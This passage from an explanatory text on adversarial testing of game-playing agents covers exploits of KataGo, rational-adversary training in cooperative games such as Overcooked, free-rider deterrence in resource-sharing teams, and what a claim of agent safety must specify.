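Researchers don't appear to have published newer win rates for trained adversaries, so the bounds in the table apply to networks more than two years old. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz in an August 2026 interview in *go lives* that the obvious cyclic attacks no longer work on KataGo, because its developers trained it on the positions it had misjudged. He believes that many other weaknesses exist, though they may be harder for people to understand. The same month, the news site 凤凰网 quoted the Chinese champion Ke Jie in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) as saying that deliberately foolish play can beat top Go AIs, even when they start with nine extra stones. Neither man gave a win rate, and Ke wasn't speaking only about KataGo.

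In July 2026, the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, as 凤凰网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin received a two-stone handicap and began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. Since v for KataGo was very low from that position, its loss in that game isn't evidence that it was exploitable. Morse says Shin's wins had nothing to do with adversarial attacks.

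### When the adversary sabotages the game

In a zero-sum game, an opponent that maximises its own payoff also minimises the agent's. In a general-sum game, these goals can conflict, so the tester has to choose between them. An opponent rewarded for its own payoff may not expose the agent to the worst case, as in the Stag Hunt, while an opponent rewarded only for harm may commit sabotage that no self-interested player would consider.

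In the Stag Hunt where the co-player can scare off all the animals, an opponent rewarded for harm learns to do so every time. Every agent then scores 0, so the test can't separate good agents from bad ones. Training against this opponent is also useless, because nothing the agent does can raise its payoff.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, rule out such sabotage by restricting the adversary. It must minimise u(σ, τ) subject to a constraint:

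τ is a best response to at least one strategy σ′ that the agent could have played.

A rational partner never scares off the game, because hunting hare always earns it more. It may hunt hare, since that is the best response to a hare hunter. The worst rational partner is therefore one who hunts hare, and an agent can guarantee at most 1/4 against rational partners, as in the original Stag Hunt.

"Rational" has a weak meaning here, since σ′ doesn't have to be the agent's actual strategy. A partner who hunts hare beside a committed stag hunter counts as rational, even though it gives up 1/4. The restriction thus allows some adversarial behaviour by the co-player as well as exploitative behaviour. In a two-player zero-sum game it changes nothing, because the most harmful reply to the agent is already a best response to it.

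Restricting the adversary to rational play also gives the agent something to learn. Lauffer and colleagues describe a game like the earlier matching game, but with an extra action that lets the partner impose a payoff of −1 on the team. An unrestricted adversary always uses this action, so the agent's choice makes no difference. A rational adversary can only refuse to match, so the agent learns to choose between its two options by coin toss, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5 against any rational partner.

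### Rational policy gradient

It's difficult to check directly whether a neural network is a best response to some possible partner. Lauffer and colleagues' algorithm, rational policy gradient, uses an extra player called a manipulator. To attack a frozen agent, it repeats these steps:

1. The adversary plays a copy of the game with the manipulator and learns only to increase its own reward there.
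2. The algorithm evaluates the updated adversary in the real game with the frozen agent.
3. It adjusts the manipulator so that the adversary's next learning step will make it worse for the agent. This uses the same kind of calculation as LOLA, which also looks ahead to another player's learning.

After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and keep the adversary. The adversary is rewarded only for doing well with a partner, so it has no incentive to learn pure sabotage. In practice, it also trains a little with the frozen agent, because a network can behave erratically with a partner it has not trained with. The best-response condition therefore holds only approximately.

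One test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes together. An agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the adversary. The agent's learned strategy depended on its partner walking clockwise around the kitchen, and the adversary walked anticlockwise. A well-meaning partner could reasonably do the same, so the flaw could matter even without an adversary.

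In another test, two players earn rewards by collecting coins of the same colour but can't see each other's position. The table shows the rewards of frozen agents trained by self-play and by two versions of the new method. The "regret" attack looks for a partner with whom the agent does badly but another player does well.

| Agent trained by | Reward in training | Unrestricted attack | Rational attack | Rational regret attack |
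|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial training with a rational adversary | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret training with a rational adversary | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted adversary did not collect coins, so every agent scored 0 against it. Only one of the two rational attacks exposed the self-play agent's fragility, so a designer who had run only the other would have missed the problem. None of these results shows that an agent is safe from a real saboteur, because the method excludes such opponents by design.

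### Free-riders on a fair team

A designer can also use trained adversaries to make agents more robust. *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, June 2026) studies teams that try to share a resource fairly and may contain a free-rider. Six agents play for 100 steps, and in each step every agent either claims the same unit of the resource or yields. A single claimer gets the whole unit. If m > 1 agents claim, they waste a fraction c of it and each receives (1 − c)/m. If nobody claims, the unit goes to whoever has the least.

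A team that always yields loses everything to one agent that always claims. With c = 0.5, a teammate who contests a claim gets 0.25 instead of nothing, and cuts the free-rider's gain from 1 to 0.25. But contesting wastes resources when nobody is free-riding, so the team must judge from past behaviour how many free-riders it contains.

Savcı measures exploitation by

ρ = (free-riders' share of everything delivered) / (their fair share).

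A lone free-rider's fair share is 1/6. If it takes 20 of 100 units, ρ = 0.20 × 6 = 1.2. A ρ of 1 means it took exactly its fair share, and 6 means it took everything.

Savcı compared two ways to train a team. One used a fixed adversary that always claimed. The other, called league training, alternated between training a new exploiter against the current team and training the team against all the exploiters so far. Savcı then froze each team and trained a fresh exploiter to maximise its own payoff. The last row shows a further test with a simple script that always claims in place of the exploiter.

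| | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-adversary team, trained exploiter | 1.90 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| League team, trained exploiter | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| League team, script that always claims | 1.28 | 1.72 | 2.29 | 3.93 |

League training reduced measured exploitation to 1.20–1.51, compared with 1.90–2.24 for the fixed adversary. However, the script did much better than the trained exploiter at high levels of waste, so the apparent success at c = 0.9 depended on the choice of opponent. The exploiter had learned to avoid punishment by claiming almost nothing until the last quarter of the match, while the script kept claiming regardless. Savcı concludes that the team deters free-riders but isn't immune to them.

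The script's high score doesn't necessarily mean that it earned more than the trained exploiter. Suppose that at c = 0.9 it claims in all 100 steps and one teammate contests 96 of them. The script gets 4 + 96 × 0.05 = 8.8 units and the other five agents share 4.8, so ρ is about 3.9, but the script has earned only about half of a fair share of 16.7. The trained exploiter's ρ of 1.20 corresponds to roughly 19 units, because the team wasted very little. A self-interested free-rider would prefer the exploiter's strategy, while an adversary would prefer the script's, which leaves the others with almost nothing. Since ρ measures a share of what is delivered, it doesn't measure how much the team has lost.

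The growing pool may not be necessary either. At the two lower levels of waste, training against a single exploiter that learned alongside the team worked about as well, so the main benefit seems to come from training against an opponent that adapts. The results also don't hold for every team size. When Savcı put the six-agent policy into a team of 24 with c = 0.9, a single free-rider reached a ρ of 8.8, because a larger team takes longer to notice it.

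### What a claim of safety must state

Suppose a company announces: "Our agent is safe in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. We trained an adversary against it, and it still averaged 0.2475 per round." A reader would need to know six things to judge this claim:

- **The opponents covered.** The company tested one adversary, but "safe" refers to every possible co-player. It should also say whether the adversary's reward was its own payoff or the harm it did to the agent.
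- **What they can see.** An adversary that can query the agent's network, as in the Go experiments, provides a harder test than one that sees only past moves.
- **The horizon.** The shortfall from v is 0.0025 per round. That is a quarter of a point over 100 rounds, but 25 points over 10,000.
- **Expected or realised payoff.** If 0.2475 is an average over many matches, the agent may have done much worse in some of them.
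- **How v was obtained.** Here anyone can compute v = 1/4 from the payoff table. In a larger game, v may be an estimate, and any error in it changes the result.
- **Whether the bound was proved, computed or only tested.** The company only ran a test, which shows that exploitability is at least 0.0025 per round. If that exceeds the sampling error, the company's own evidence contradicts the word "safe".

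If the agent plays tit-for-tat, the company could make a much stronger claim: "Against any co-player, even one that knows our agent's strategy and sees every past move, our agent's actual total payoff in a match of any length is at most 1/4 below the maximin total. We computed the maximin value v from the payoff table and proved the bound." If the agent is a neural network that has behaved like tit-for-tat so far, the company should claim less: "In 1,000 matches of 100 rounds, an adversary trained for a million rounds to lower our agent's payoff held it to an average of 0.2475 per round."
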